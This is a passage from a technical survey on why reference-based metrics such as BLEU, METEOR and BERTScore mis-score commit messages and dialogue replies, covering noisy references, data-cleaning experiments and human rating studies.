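If typical wording raises scores, high-scoring generators should use it more often than developers do. In *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (2023), Dong, Lou and colleagues tested five neural generators on 90,661 Java commits. They used a program to find recurring phrases in the generated messages, then merged these by hand into four patterns: "Add ...", "Remove unused ..." (or "unnecessary"), "Fix ..." and "Don't ...".

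About 47% of the developers' messages in the test set fit one of the patterns, compared with 86% to 90% of the generators' messages. The generated messages were also short, averaging fewer than five tokens.

Consistent with the prediction, the generators used the developers' most common pattern for each kind of diff far more often than the developers did. When a diff only adds lines, 39% of developers' messages fit the "Add" pattern, compared with 60% of generated ones. When a diff only deletes lines, 24% of developers' messages fit the "Remove" pattern, compared with 69% of generated ones. When a diff does both, 30% of developers' messages fit the "Fix" pattern, compared with 61% of generated ones.

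BLEU scores were also about twice as high on commits where the developer had used one of the patterns. The best generator, FIRA, scored 23.57 on those and 12.17 on the rest. When Dong and colleagues replaced some of the pattern messages in the training data with other messages, the generators used the patterns less, and their overall BLEU score fell. A researcher who did this to make the messages more varied, and relied on BLEU to judge the result, would have seen only the lower score.

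In another experiment, every token in the diff was replaced with a mark for whether its line was added, deleted or unchanged, so the generators couldn't see any of the code. FIRA's BLEU fell only from 17.48 to 15.42, which was still higher than the scores of two generators that could see the code. A model with this input can guess that a developer probably wrote "Add" or "Fix" something, but it can't identify which method changed.

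This doesn't prove that BLEU caused the habit, because the generators learned to predict developers' messages, which favours common phrasing with or without BLEU. Dong and colleagues blame the models' poor grasp of code, which makes them rely on the marks for added and deleted code. The two explanations are compatible, since a model with a poor grasp of code can produce little except typical phrasing, which still gets a good share of the available BLEU points.

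Typical phrasing was also often wrong. In one commit, the developer trimmed spaces from scripts before compiling them and said so in the message, but all five generators produced a "Fix" message too general to be useful. Dong and colleagues conclude that many of the pattern messages should have been different. These generators are much weaker than current language models, which may rely less on patterns.

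### Dialogue as the extreme case

Valid replies in a casual conversation vary even more than valid commit messages, and researchers who evaluated chatbots ran into the problem earlier.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) gives an example in which one person suggests seeing a movie. In the reference reply, the other person declines and proposes something more active. The model's reply accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's BLEU score is 0. Because the replies mean opposite things, even a metric that compared their meanings perfectly would penalize the model's reply.

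To see how much this matters, the researchers asked 25 volunteers to rate, from 1 to 5, five replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 conversations from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the best overlap metric was BLEU limited to single words and pairs, which had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the ratings. On Ubuntu, no metric had a significant correlation. The metrics mostly matched the ratings poorly even though the volunteers agreed closely with each other. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at about 0.95.

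There were only 100 replies in each domain, and the models are now old, but a later study found the problem on a much larger test set. For *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) paid people to write four more replies for each of 6,740 points in 1,000 everyday conversations. Other people rated a sample of the new replies and judged 92% of them appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the original replies.

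They then scored one of the new human replies as if it came from a chatbot, using the original reply as the only reference. The human replies scored below some of the models on every overlap metric. On ROUGE-L, for example, the human replies got 0.168 and the best model got 0.209. When the researchers scored each reply against the closest of several references, the ROUGE-L score rose to 0.350 for the human replies and 0.304 for the best model. Human replies then came first on all the overlap metrics, although one model stayed slightly ahead on two metrics that compare word meanings.

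Gupta and colleagues point out that scoring against a single reference may favour models that give bland replies such as "I don't know", because these consist of common words. The same effect occurs with "Remove code .", where a vague message scores higher than a specific one. Four years later, *RADE* (2023) still described the same problem, in which many replies with different meanings are suitable but there is only one reference. It proposes a trained evaluator that uses the reference as a guide.

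### Do the errors average out?

Defenders of single-reference scoring can reply that nobody should trust the score of one message, but that errors cancel out over thousands of them. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues made this argument in *BLEU* (2002), where they accepted that a source sentence usually has many perfect translations. BLEU heavily penalises a system that writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia". They argued that such penalties cancel out when researchers compare systems, as long as the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from several translators with different styles.

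They also tested a single reference, picked at random from four translations of each of 40 news stories, and their five systems stayed in the same order. They concluded that one reference per sentence may be enough on a large test set, provided that the translations don't all come from the same translator. Most of the comparisons were easy, however. The systems were three commercial programs and two human translators, with BLEU scores from 0.05 to 0.26 against two references. Only two of the programs were close, at 0.083 and 0.093, so theirs was the only order that a small preference for one style over another was likely to change.

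The argument is right about random error, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the test set's size. Whether a developer wrote "missing import" or "add h2o_hosts" is largely chance, and a generator that loses points on one commit will gain them on another.

A metric's systematic preference for one kind of message doesn't shrink as the test set grows. In the invented example with three kinds of message, the generator that always names the changed code has an expected lead of 0.155 over the one that writes as developers do. Chance would typically shift this gap by about 0.055 in either direction on 100 commits and by about 0.0055 on 10,000, but the expected lead would be 0.155 in both cases. A larger test set would only make researchers more confident in a difference that has nothing to do with quality. Similarly, in the dialogue study, the human replies still scored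 below the models' replies on 6,740 test items.

Having many authors doesn't solve this either. Commit message datasets draw on hundreds of projects, so they easily meet the condition that the references come from more than one writer. But the 60%, 25% and 15% in the example already reflect the habits of many writers. The preference remains because some habits are more common than others, and it cancels only if the systems being compared are equally close to the common habits.

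That is plausible for two versions of the same generator that write in the same style. It is much less plausible when one system copies old messages written by developers, as the Findbugs generator does, and the other is a language model with its own way of phrasing things.

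## Do metrics that compare meaning solve the problem?

Metrics that compare meaning solve only part of the problem. Learned metrics can match "delete" with "remove", so they help when a candidate makes the reference's point in other words. They don't help much when a valid candidate makes a different point, as commit messages often do. In a test on commit messages, two common learned metrics agreed with human ratings less well than METEOR did. Learned metrics have a better record in translation, where valid outputs share most of their content and researchers have many years of human ratings to train on.

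### How BERTScore compares two texts

BERTScore relies on a language model such as BERT, a neural network trained to predict missing words in a large collection of text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with similar uses get similar embeddings. A token's embedding also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "branch" gets one embedding in a message about unreachable code and another in a message about merging Git branches. The model splits words outside its vocabulary, including many method names, into shorter pieces, each with its own embedding.

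BERTScore then measures the similarity of every candidate token to every reference token, using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, combine these similarities as follows:

```
recall    = average over reference tokens of the highest
            similarity to any candidate token
precision = average over candidate tokens of the highest
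            similarity to any reference token
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The matching is greedy, so each token is paired with its most similar partner even if that partner is already paired with another token, whereas METEOR uses each word only once.

The table below scores the three candidates for "Remove dead code ." with invented similarities. For simplicity, identical words get a similarity of exactly 1, although in practice their embeddings differ slightly from sentence to sentence. Each middle column gives the best match for one reference token.

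| Candidate | Remove | dead | code | . | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unused code . | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Remove dead link . | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Delete unreachable branch . | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |

"Remove unused code ." now scores higher than the wrong message, "Remove dead link .", whereas BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scored the two equally. "Delete unreachable branch ." also scores much higher than before, but still below the wrong message, because three slightly different words lower the score more than one wrong word does. Real embeddings might reverse that order, but the formula doesn't prevent a wrong message from scoring higher than a valid one.

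Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight, as CIDEr does. With the invented word counts from the CIDEr example, this version would reduce the recall lead of "Remove unused code ." over "Remove dead link ." from 0.05 to less than 0.02, because the wrong message contains the rare word "dead".

Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences get fairly high values. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, and rescale each score x to (x − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.70, the three scores in the table would become 0.83, 0.67 and 0.33. The order stays the same, but a paper that reports rescaled scores will show much lower numbers than one that reports raw ones.

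The paper gives an example of the advantage over overlap metrics. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is the better paraphrase. Embeddings can also reflect a change in word order, such as from "A because B" to "B because A". The matching step ignores position, so any sensitivity to order has to come from the embeddings.

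### Sentence embeddings and metrics trained on ratings

Sentence-BERT (SBERT) compares whole texts. It runs each text through a language model separately, pools the token embeddings into a single vector, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Because it doesn't match individual tokens, two messages of different lengths can still have similar vectors. But one wrong method name may hardly change the vector of a message that is otherwise about the same thing as the reference.

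The language models behind BERTScore and SBERT were not trained on human judgments of translation or commit message quality. But BLEURT and COMET use language models that were fine-tuned to predict the scores human raters gave to translations.

BLEURT takes the candidate and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source text, the sentence to translate. COMET turns each of the three texts into an embedding and predicts a rating from the embeddings. The 2022 version was trained on ratings that the organisers of an annual translation competition collected between 2017 and 2019, and on another collection of translation ratings. Its sister metric COMETKiwi was trained on the same ratings but uses the source and the candidate but no reference.

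### Different words and different content

In one pair from Zeng and colleagues, the reference is "[Tiny]Remove duplicated assignment" and the candidate is "Remove redundant GcsClient instantiation". A learned metric that compares meaning can match "duplicated" with "redundant", and perhaps "assignment" with "instantiation", as well as the shared "Remove", so it can give the candidate a reasonable score. It will still deduct something for the class name `GcsClient`, which has no counterpart in the reference.

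In the `hash_create` commit, the developer described a new feature and the model listed the changed code, so even a perfect comparison of meaning would give the pair a low score. The information that connects the two messages is in the diff, which BERTScore, SBERT and BLEURT do not take as input.

Partial credit for different content doesn't remove the preference for typical messages either. In the earlier invented example with three kinds of valid message, suppose that a learned metric gives 1 to two messages that make the same point in any words, and 0.4 to two messages that make different valid points:

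| What the generator writes | Exact matching | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the changed code | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Always describes the new behaviour | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Always gives the reason | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Varies in the same proportions as developers | 0.445 | 0.667 |

Every score in the last column is 0.4 plus 0.6 times the score beside it, so the generators stay in the same order. The gaps between generators and the random variation between commits both shrink by 40%, so a researcher would be just as likely with either column to find a statistically significant difference between generators that all write valid messages.

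### Results on commit messages

Zeng and colleagues compared six reference-based metrics with developers' ratings of 400 generated messages. They repeated the comparison for the 236 commits whose reference the raters scored at least 2.5 out of 4 on What. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the What ratings.

| Metric | All 400 messages | 236 with good references |
|---|---|---|
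| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| CIDEr | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With 400 messages, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. METEOR's lead over BERTScore is too large to be chance, but its lead over sentence embeddings is less certain. Better references raised nearly all the correlations, and METEOR still led. For Why, no metric had a correlation above 0.20 on the full set. METEOR was again first, followed by sentence embeddings at 0.18 and BERTScore at 0.12.

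METEOR, a 2005 metric with a synonym dictionary, beats the neural BERTScore, possibly because it gives recall nine times the weight of precision, whereas BERTScore weights them equally. A candidate loses precision when it includes correct details that the developer left out, and raters may well like those details. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used general-purpose language models, RoBERTa-large for BERTScore and the small MiniLM for the sentence embeddings, so a model built for code might do better. They did not test BLEURT or COMET.

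### Results on code summaries

Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025) tested newer embeddings on code summarisation, the task of writing a short description of a function. In *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, they compared metrics with two sets of human ratings. People rated the overall quality of each summary in the set from Roy and colleagues, and how similar each summary was to the reference in the set from Haque and colleagues (2022). The table gives Spearman correlations.

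| Metric | Overall quality | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| METEOR | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| gte-base-en (newer embeddings) | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| voyage-code-3 (embeddings for code) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| SIDE | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The embeddings measure similarity well. Their correlations with the similarity ratings are between 0.76 and 0.81, but their correlations with the quality ratings are only about half as high. One would expect this drop if a summary can be good without resembling the reference, as Robinson and Kummerfeld say it can. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the two sets of ratings cover different summaries and come from different raters. Robinson and Kummerfeld add that nearly all the references in these datasets come straight from GitHub with little checking.

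METEOR reaches 0.75 on similarity, which is not statistically significantly different from voyage-code-3. So for these summaries, METEOR's dictionary and stemmer capture most of what embeddings capture about similarity. The newer embeddings improve on SBERT for both kinds of rating, and they are cheap, with voyage-code-3 costing about $0.000002 per summary.

SIDE, which Mastropaolo and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares a summary with the code instead of the reference, using a model trained to tell whether the two fit. It has the lowest correlation with similarity in the table, but it does better on quality than SBERT and all three overlap metrics. The gain over SBERT is small, 0.38 against 0.36, and voyage-code-3 does better than SIDE without using the code. Using the code doesn't guarantee a good metric, because the model also has to interpret the code well.

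Researchers have been slow to adopt learned metrics. Robinson and Kummerfeld checked ten code summarisation papers from 2024. Six used only overlap metrics, three also used embedding-based metrics, and one used only human raters.

### The record in translation

Learned metrics have done best in translation. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on data from the 2018 competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Its average scores for whole systems correlated with human judgement more closely than BLEU's in 13 of 14 translation directions. Most gains were small, since BLEU's correlation was already above 0.94 in every direction except the two involving Turkish. BERTScore did worse only from Turkish to English, where its correlation was 0.50 against BLEU's 0.66, but there were only five systems to compare.

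Metrics trained on human ratings improved on BLEU more than metrics that compare embeddings did. The WMT organisers put "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their report on the 2022 round. In the 2024 round, average agreement with human ratings was 0.589 for BLEU, 0.617 for BERTScore, 0.686 for BLEURT, 0.688 for the 2022 version of COMET, and 0.725 for the best entry. BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of words, scored about 0.03 higher than BLEU. BLEURT and COMET, which are trained on ratings, scored about 0.07 higher than BERTScore.

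*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports more complicated results from the next round, covering 14 language pairs with references. At both levels, the figures measure how often a metric orders pairs of translations or systems as the human raters did, adjusted for ties or uncertainty. The last column excludes translation systems that their developers had probably tuned to score well on automatic metrics.

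| Metric | Segment level | System level | System level, without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (embeddings) | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |

COMET, which had been well ahead of BLEU a year earlier, came out behind it. Tuning systems for COMET explains the system-level gap, because COMET matches BLEU once those systems are removed. A translation system trained to raise its COMET score will get high scores, some of them undeserved. Lavie and colleagues therefore warn against judging a system with any metric used in its training. The same would apply to a commit message generator trained to raise its BERTScore.

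But a tie is still far short of the lead in 2024. Lavie and colleagues suggest several other causes, including deliberately difficult source texts, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair and a wider range of languages. They say the result needs further analysis. Lavie told Slator, a news site for the translation industry, that metrics trained on older data, especially COMET, had picked up the biases of that data.

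In 2026 the competition moved further from similarity scores. WMT (2026) asked participants to mark the errors in each translation and grade them as minor or major. It supplied references for only some of the languages. Its planned baselines were xCOMET, a trained metric that marks errors, and four large language models. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

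### What translation has that commit messages lack

Trained metrics need ratings, and translation has unusually many. MetricX-25, a 2025 competition entry, was trained on ratings from nine competitions held between 2015 and 2023. Robinson and Kummerfeld think larger and better datasets probably explain why trained metrics lead in translation but not in code summarisation. For commit messages, Zeng and colleagues collected ratings for 800 messages, half of them written by developers. That is enough to test a metric but very little to train one.

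Researchers also can't simply reuse a metric trained on translation. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2019 that metrics trained on ratings may work poorly on new kinds of text, even when the language and task are familiar. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) tested translation metrics on chemistry texts, a subject they had not been trained for. Much of their apparent robustness disappeared once the researchers accounted for disagreement among the human annotators, and on chemistry the metrics did worse than people. Commit messages differ from news translations much more than chemistry translations do, and COMET's training included no diffs as source texts.

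Valid translations also vary less than valid commit messages. A translator may choose between "economy of East Asia" and "East Asian economy", but can't leave out the economy and explain why the article was written. Valid translations of a sentence therefore differ mostly in wording and order, which embeddings can account for. By contrast, among the good commit messages that METEOR scored low, about twice as many made a different point from the reference as made the same point in other words.

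Finally, a metric that uses the source can score a correct translation highly even when the reference is unhelpful. In the 2025 round, the metrics that rely entirely on the reference did much worse on the language pairs where human raters had ranked the reference low. Compared with the pairs with the best references, system-level figures there were 0.148 lower for BERTScore and 0.151 lower for BLEU, but only 0.043 lower for COMET, which also uses the source. The comparison covers just a few language pairs, which also differ in other ways. Most reference-free language models did better on the pairs with poor references.

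## What happens when the reference itself is uninformative or machine-made?

Poor references distort scores in both directions. Some follow such a fixed pattern that a generator can reproduce them almost word for word without understanding the change, which raises its score. Others contain so little information that a more informative message shares few words with them and gets a lower score despite being better. Researchers call both kinds of reference noisy, a term that covers messages that are written by a program, trivial, vague, or wrong.

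### How common noisy messages are

Many commits have an empty message or one of only a few words. Tian and colleagues cite figures from Dyer, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), who presented a tool in *Boa* for querying hundreds of thousands of software projects. In more than 23,000 open-source projects, about 14% of the commit messages were empty, 66% had only a few words, and 10% contained normal descriptive English sentences. Cortés-Coy and colleagues (2014), in *On Automatically Generating Commit Messages via Summarization of Source Code Changes*, cite another study, whose researchers discarded 10% of over 600,000 messages and work descriptions because they were empty, had fewer than two words or made no sense. Although empty messages can't serve as references, many short ones do.

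Other messages come from programs. Git writes "merge branch ..." when a developer combines two lines of work, release tools add messages for new versions, and Dependabot commits updates to the libraries a project uses. Tian and colleagues removed such messages from five popular Java projects before they started reading. This cut the collection by 30%, from 41,886 commits to 29,348. The share removed ranged from 16% to 42% across the projects.

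They then classified 1,597 of the remaining messages, all written by people. On average, 56% contained both What and Why, 28% only What and 12% only Why. Another 65 messages, about 4%, contained neither. Some of these were a single word, such as "Polish", and others indicated only that something had changed, such as "Loader changes". One, "Kent & Erich patch swallowing in Merlin", had nothing to do with the code.

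Tian and colleagues conclude that about 44% of messages need improvement, even though they counted a link to a bug report as a Why and chose active projects where they expected good messages. Not all of these messages are useless as references, because one with a clear What and no Why is still a fair reference for a generator that sees only the diff. The 4% with neither are useless as references, and the rest vary in usefulness.

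Researchers also make references less informative when they prepare the data. Jiang and colleagues cut each message to its first sentence and deleted issue numbers. *CommitBench*, a 2024 dataset, likewise treats issue numbers and web links as irrelevant. Yet 19 of the 271 good messages that Tian and colleagues sampled gave the reason for the change only through such a link, so deleting the link leaves them without a reason.

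### The 2018 cleaning experiment

Liu and colleagues investigated why the 2017 model by Jiang and colleagues reached a BLEU of 31.92, which the original study had not examined. They randomly picked 200 messages the model had generated for the test set, and two raters scored how similar each was to its reference. The raters gave 71 messages a 6 or 7 out of 7. For 70 of these, the training data contained a nearly identical message with a similar diff, and for 37% of the 71, the reference was noisy.

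Liu and colleagues found two kinds of noise. The first was bot messages, and all those they identified came from one program in the repository of Liferay Portal, a large Java project. In their example, the program replaced two long identifiers in a file called `.gitrepo`, and the reference was "ignore Update ' modules / apps / foundation / portal / ." The text breaks off at the dot, probably because the software that extracted first sentences mistook the dot in `.gitrepo` for a full stop. The 2017 model produced the same broken text, except with a capital "I".

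The second kind was trivial messages, such as "update changelog", "bump version" and "modify dockerfile". People write these, but they only repeat what the list of changed files shows. Bot messages made up 12.8% of the test set and trivial ones 3.2%, or 16.0% in total. The training set had almost the same share of these messages.

Liu and colleagues deleted the noisy commits from the training, validation and test data and retrained the model with Jiang and colleagues' scripts. They also wrote a much simpler generator, NNGen, which doesn't learn anything. For each new diff, it finds the five training diffs with the most similar word frequencies, picks the one with the highest BLEU score against the new diff, and copies its message. The table gives both generators' BLEU scores and the n-gram precisions behind them.

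| Data | Generator | BLEU | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2017 model | 31.92 | 38.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Original | NNGen | 38.55 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Cleaned | 2017 model | 14.19 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Cleaned | NNGen | 16.42 | 27.6 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

Removing 16% of the commits cut the model's score by more than half, and the n-gram precisions suggest why. Precision normally falls steadily as the n-grams get longer, because a message with some of the right words rarely has them in long unbroken runs. On the original data, however, the 4-gram precision was about as high as the 2-gram precision, which happens when a generator gets some messages completely right and most others almost completely wrong. On the cleaned data, precision fell in the usual way.

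### Where the lost points came from

Cleaning also made the training set smaller, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop. Tao and colleagues later ran an experiment that makes this unlikely. They trained the 2017 model on the original data, and its B-Norm score was 94.43 on the noisy test messages and 19.09 on the rest of the test set. When they trained it without the noisy messages, its score on the rest rose to 21.60, even though it had fewer training examples.

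The original test set had 3,000 commits and the cleaned one had 2,521, so 479 were noisy. The two partial scores combine to give the model's published B-Norm score on the whole set, apart from rounding:

```
(479 × 94.43 + 2,521 × 19.09) / 3,000 = 31.1
```

The noisy commits are 16% of the test set but contribute almost half of the score. The score therefore depends strongly on the mix of commits. By the same calculation, the same model would have scored about 42 if 30% of the test set had been noisy, and 19 if none of it had been.

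The model could score so well on the noisy part because nearly all of those messages were also in its training set. Tao and colleagues report that 29.13% of the messages in the original test set occur in the training set, compared with 16.02% in the cleaned version, or about 874 messages before cleaning and 404 after. Cleaning therefore removed about 470 exact copies of training messages, which make up about 98% of the 479 noisy messages.

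A bot always writes the same message for the same kind of change, so a generator that has learned the pattern can reproduce the reference without guessing among valid messages, and it gets a perfect score. A language model that has never seen the pattern would probably describe the changed identifiers in `.gitrepo` in its own words and score close to zero, even if the description is accurate.

Templates can also hide errors. In another commit, the reference was "prepare release HikariCP - 1 . 3 . 8" and the 2017 model wrote "Prepare release HikariCP - 1 . 3 . 9". The version number is the only part a reader couldn't guess, and the model got it wrong. The message still scores about 88 under B-Norm because eight of its nine tokens match. This commit comes from the cleaned data, but its wording looks like a release tool's output, so some machine-made messages probably survived the cleaning.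 Liu and colleagues say they removed only the messages that fit their patterns.

### What a copying program reveals

NNGen, which only copies old messages, had a higher BLEU score than the neural model, by 21% on the original data and 16% on the cleaned data. The neural model's score of 31.92 is therefore weak evidence that it could interpret code. NNGen took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the neural model took 38 hours to train.

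Noise only partly explains why copying works. Most test diffs closely resembled some training diff, and over 70% of the commits in the dataset changed files other than code, such as settings and documentation, where the same edits recur. NNGen does much worse where there is less to copy. Its B-Norm score was 34.74 on the original data, 23.07 on the cleaned data and 9.07 on another Java dataset, whose creators had removed duplicates, punctuation and commits that changed no code. The missing duplicates therefore don't explain the whole drop.

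Liu and colleagues also asked six PhD students to score both generators' messages for 200 cleaned commits, from 0 (no similarity to the reference) to 4 (identical in meaning). NNGen averaged 1.46 and the neural model 1.34, a statistically significant but small difference. About 58% of NNGen's messages and 64% of the neural model's scored 0 or 1.

Researchers have cleaned their data more carefully since then. Tao and colleagues applied the 2018 filters to their own dataset and removed merges and reversals, which together reduced it from 3.69 to 3.42 million commits. *CommitBench* also filters out messages in other languages and uses a longer list of trivial patterns. But Zhang, Qiu and colleagues still list noisy data as one of three widespread threats to published results in their critical review of the field, *Automatic Commit Message Generation* (2024). They removed bot messages and meaningless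 messages from the commits of 1,000 popular Java projects and compared four leading generators before and after. They warn that noise can teach generators to write bad messages and can also inflate their scores.

### When the better message scores lower

Filters like these catch messages with a recognisable form, but many vague references look like ordinary sentences. *Using Large Language Models for Commit Message Generation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Java class that stores data in a MongoDB database. The commit changes the line `private String name;` to `private String name = "default";`. The developer's message was "Fixing mongo storage provider name." A reader learns that something about the name was wrong, but not what changed.

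Three of the generated messages got these scores:

| Generator | Message | B-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Set default value for name in MongoDBStorageProvider. | 16.51 |
| NNGen | Initialize ExternalComponent with empty strings. | 19.30 |
| 2017 model | Modify reference to static field name. | 22.83 |

ChatGPT's message is the only correct one, and both raters in the study chose it as the best of all the candidates, including the developer's, but it has the lowest score of the three. NNGen's message is about a different class and shares only the full stop with the reference, while ChatGPT's shares the full stop and "name". NNGen's message still scores higher because it is shorter, and the extra matches that B-Norm's smoothing adds raise the score of a shorter message by more, which outweighs ChatGPT's one matching word.

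If the developer had written "Set default name in MongoDBStorageProvider," the same ChatGPT message for the same code change would have scored about 51 instead of 16.51.

A reference can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues show the trivial reference "update changelog", for which the 2017 model generated "Updated changelog". The diff deletes the whole changelog file. Under the 2005 METEOR formula, "Updated changelog" scores 0.94, while "Delete changelog", which describes the change correctly, scores 0.25.

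### Developers' messages as seen by raters

If references are often this poor, people should sometimes prefer the generated message, and in several studies they did. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took 366 Java commits and collected eight candidate messages for each: one from the developer, four from older generators, and three from language models (ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta). Two of the researchers then chose the message that best fit each diff, seeing the candidates in random order without their sources.

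A language model's message won 78% of the time and the developer's won 13.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because they supplied three of the eight candidates. But the larger Llama 2 alone won 32.8% of the time and ChatGPT alone won 31.8%, each about two and a half times as often as the developer. The smaller Llama 2 did about as well as the developers, and the four older generators together won about 9%.

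Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation*, used ratings instead of a single choice. They were testing C3Gen, which finds code related to a change and adds it to the model's prompt. For 370 commits from Apache projects, two of the researchers rated the developer's message and the generated ones from 1 to 5, again in random order. The table shows the scores for the developers' messages and for those from models that saw only the diff.

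| Message written by | Clarity | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3.08 | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.36 | 3.98 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.46 | 4.43 | 4.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.94 | 3.51 | 4.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.84 | 3.57 | 4.30 |

The developers' messages came last on all three qualities, and also scored below those of every model that used C3Gen. Filters had already removed bot commits, merges, reverts and messages shorter than five words from the dataset. Even so, a generator could get a perfect BLEU score here only by reproducing messages that the raters gave 2.69 out of 5 for completeness. The models' BLEU scores were between 8.8 and 10.1.

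There are reasons to discount both studies. Each relied on two raters who were also authors of the paper, and the two papers share three authors. The raters probably noticed where some messages came from, because the generated examples that Xiong, Zhang and colleagues print begin with labels such as "fix(dag_processing):" and the developers' messages do not.

The rating criteria may also have worked against the developers. Completeness meant covering all the changes in the diff, and correctness meant matching the diff, so a developer gained little by explaining the reason for a change. In one commit, the developer wrote `Fix DAGs being deactivated as "deleted"` (a DAG is a kind of automated workflow). A model that saw only the diff wrote "fix(dag_processing): Use relative path for DAG file deactivation and add test". A rater can check the model's description of the edit line by line, but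 may not be able to confirm from the diff the fault that the developer named. This might explain why the developers scored lowest on correctness.

Other evidence suggests that the raters were not simply biased. Zeng and colleagues' raters, who also judged the messages blind, gave 164 of the 400 developer-written messages less than 2.5 out of 4 on What. Discounting the ratings would not make the metrics reliable. If the raters were right, the references are poor. If the developers' messages were better than the ratings suggest because they draw on knowledge from outside the diff, no generator that sees only the diff could be expected to match them. In both cases, a low similarity score is weak evidence of the generated message's quality.

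### The same problem in news summaries

Summarisation researchers found much the same thing in a field with professional writers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) examined two standard collections of news articles, CNN/DM and XSUM, whose reference summaries are texts that the news sites published with the articles. The researchers hired freelance writers to produce new summaries, then asked online workers to rate 100 of them by the same method as the original references.

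| Summaries | Faithful to the article (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |

The freelancers, who had clear instructions, wrote summaries that were rated much higher than the original references and close to those of Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI language model of the time. So the original references' poor ratings reflect where those references came from and don't mean that people write worse summaries than models.

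The faithfulness score matters most for a reference-based metric. Raters found that more than a third of the original references contained something the article did not support. A summariser that sticks to the article can't reproduce such a reference in full, so it loses points for being accurate.

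## Can a reference-based metric put models in the wrong order?

Yes, and it has happened in published comparisons of commit message generators. It can happen when one system writes in the style of the references and another doesn't.

### How style can outweigh correctness

Suppose that a metric gives 60 points to a valid message worded like the reference, 20 to a valid message worded some other way, and 10 to an invalid one. System X writes a valid message for 95% of commits, but only 20% of its valid messages match the reference's wording. System Y is right only half the time, but 80% of its valid messages match, perhaps because it learned from messages by the same developers. Their expected scores are:

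```
X: 0.95 × (0.20 × 60 + 0.80 × 20) + 0.05 × 10 = 27.1
Y: 0.50 × (0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 20) + 0.50 × 10 = 31.0
```

Y scores higher although it is wrong ten times as often. The metric is reasonable for single messages, since a valid message always scores at least twice as high as an invalid one. But even if only 41% of Y's messages were valid, Y would still tie with X. X could tie with Y without becoming more accurate, by matching the references' wording in 30% of its valid messages instead of 20%.

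A larger test set doesn't help, as in the earlier example with three kinds of valid message. X would come out ahead by luck about 9% of the time with 100 commits and almost never with 1,000.

An experiment by Tao and colleagues gives some idea of how much real scores depend on familiarity with a project. They trained a neural generator called NMT in three ways and tested it on the same commits from one project, then repeated this for five programming languages. Trained only on other projects, it had an average BLEU of 3.57. Trained only on earlier data from the same project, it reached 14.45, and with both kinds of data it reached 17.02. Some of the gain must come from learning the project's code, which also makes messages more accurate, and the experiment can't separate that from learning how its developers phrase things.

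The order of the generators changed too. With a random split of the data, NNGen, which copies the message of a similar past commit, had the highest average B-Norm of five generators, at 17.82. When the training data excluded the test projects, NNGen fell to fourth place with 5.97 because it had no messages from those projects to copy. PtrGNCMsg, a neural model that can copy words from the diff, came first with 8.61.

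### Older generators against language models

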